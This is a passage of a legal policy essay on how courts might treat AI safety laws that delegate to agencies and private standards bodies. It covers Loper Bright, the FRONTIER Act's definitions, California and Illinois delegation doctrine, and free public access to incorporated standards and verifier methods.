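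*Loper Bright* concerns the meaning of statutes, so it matters less for the scientific part of the decision, such as predicting whether a model has a 1 in 500 or a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an epidemic. Courts review those predictions by asking whether the agency considered the evidence and explained its conclusion. In a 1983 case about nuclear waste, the Supreme Court said that judges should be most deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science.

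Congress can also give an agency discretion expressly. *Loper Bright* recognises that a statute may authorise an agency to define a term, to fill in the details of a scheme, or to regulate under a flexible word such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". A reviewing court then checks that the agency stayed within its limits and gave good reasons.

The FRONTIER Act does this in some places and omits it where it matters most. Section 3(d) tells the Under Secretary to set criteria for what counts as a "substantial modification" of a model. Section 3(f) refers to thresholds at the level "the Under Secretary determines" is best. The definition of acceptable mitigation contains no such words. The Under Secretary could argue that the power to set minimum requirements for assessments covers the point, but a better definition would avoid the argument:

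> "Acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" means the levels that the Under Secretary determines by regulation to be necessary to protect the public, after considering the probability and size of the risk, the model's benefits beyond those of existing models, and the cost and effectiveness of available safeguards.

The listed factors guide the Under Secretary, which helps the delegation meet the intelligible principle test, and judges can see from the word "determines" that the decision is the Under Secretary's. The definition also lets the Under Secretary require a cheap safeguard even for a model whose benefits already exceed its risks.

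Other loose wording in the bill is riskier than it would have been before 2024. The bill's condition for licensing a verifier is impossible to meet if read literally, so a developer facing a strict verifier could ask a court to cancel the licence. A judge who preferred the literal reading would no longer have to accept the Under Secretary's more practical one.

Approved private standards often contain unclear terms too. Federal courts can still defer to an agency's reasonable reading of its own ambiguous regulation, within limits that the Supreme Court tightened in 2019, but it is uncertain how long they will be able to. Law360's *Could A Criminal Sentencing Case Upend Loper Bright?* reports that in October 2026 Justice Neil Gorsuch worried that deferring to the US Sentencing Commission's reading of its guidelines could blow a "pretty big hole" in the rejection of deference. The other justices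 seemed less concerned. An agency can avoid relying on this deference by defining the important terms in the regulation that approves the standard.

### State constitutions

State courts apply their own states' constitutions to state laws, and *Loper Bright* does not govern how they interpret state statutes. Courts might therefore uphold a clause in a federal statute but strike down the same clause in a state one, or the reverse.

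California's courts require the legislature to decide fundamental policy itself and to provide safeguards against abuse. In *Kugler v. Yocum* (1968), the state supreme court considered a proposed Alhambra ordinance that tied firefighters' pay to pay in Los Angeles. Los Angeles could change the figure at any time, but the court found no unlawful delegation because the ordinance itself set the fundamental policy, parity with Los Angeles, and Los Angeles had its own reasons not to pay too much.

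This gives a current-edition clause a better chance in California than under federal law. The safeguard is weaker for AI, though, because a committee of developers has good reason to avoid standards that are too costly, while the public needs protection from standards that are too lax. In *Bayside Timber Co. v. Board of Supervisors* (1971), a California appeals court struck down a similar arrangement, a forestry law that had let timber owners and operators write the logging rules. A law would run little risk of being struck down on these grounds if a state agency chose the private verifiers and their audits were only evidence in court.

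Illinois courts look more closely at the statute's contents. In *Stofer v. Motor Vehicle Casualty Co.* (1977), the state supreme court said the legislature must identify the people and activities an agency may regulate, the harm it should prevent, and the general means it may use. The state's frontier AI law already identifies the people, activities and harm. If legislators asked the emergency management agency to write auditing standards, they would also need to identify the means, such as rules on auditors' independence, access and evidence.

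The existing Illinois law has a different weakness, which is that its phrase "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" could mean whatever the profession later accepts. The phrase resembles a current-edition clause, except that it doesn't name who writes the standards. A developer fined over a poor audit could argue that it had no fair warning of what the law required. Naming an agency to write or approve the standards would answer that objection. The agency would then have to adopt each new edition of a private standard separately, because the Illinois Administrative Procedure Act lets rules incorporate only a dated edition, not later amendments.

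### Whether the public can read the standard

Private standards bodies often earn much of their income from selling their texts. ISO/IEC 42001 costs roughly 200 Swiss francs, which is little for a frontier developer but adds up for a journalist or small research group that needs a dozen standards. When a law makes such a text compulsory, people may have to pay to find out what the law requires. Federal law allows an agency to incorporate an outside standard only if it is "reasonably available" to the people affected, which does not have to mean free.

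ASTM, which publishes the toy standard, and two other standards bodies sued Public.Resource.Org, a nonprofit that posts legally binding standards online. In September 2023 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that it was fair use for the nonprofit to post, for free, standards that agencies had incorporated into law. The court did not hold that a standard loses its copyright when it becomes law, so ASTM can still sell copies, and the ruling may not protect a business that also sells them. The Fifth Circuit had gone further in 2002, when it held that anyone could copy a model building code that two Texas towns had enacted. But it treated laws that merely refer to an outside standard as a different case, and most AI laws would be of that kind.

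The European Court of Justice considered the matter in a freedom of information case. Public.Resource.Org and an Irish group, Right to Know, had asked the European Commission for four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety, and the Commission had refused in order to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests. In March 2024 the Court annulled the refusal. It reasoned that harmonised standards are part of EU law because of their legal effects, and that the public's interest in knowing the law outweighed those commercial interests. The Court also left copyright in the standards in place. Its ruling lets people obtain a standard from the government, whereas the American ruling protects people who already have a copy and want to share it.

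A legislature can settle this itself, rather than leave it to the courts, by refusing to approve any standard that its publisher won't post in full and free of charge. It can replace the publisher's lost sales revenue with a levy on large developers. The body that writes the American grid standards is funded mainly by compulsory charges and already posts its standards online for free.

Licensed verifiers could create a worse problem than a paywall, because people might be unable to see their methods even if they paid. The FRONTIER Act requires the Under Secretary to protect trade secrets in the verification process, and a verifier could claim that its whole method is a trade secret. Developers would then have to meet criteria that outside researchers could not examine. Some secrecy is necessary, since a developer could train a model on published test questions, and a detailed account of how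 to steal weights would help thieves. The law could require each verifier to publish what it tests, what result counts as a failure and how often it repeats the test, while letting it keep the questions and attack techniques confidential.
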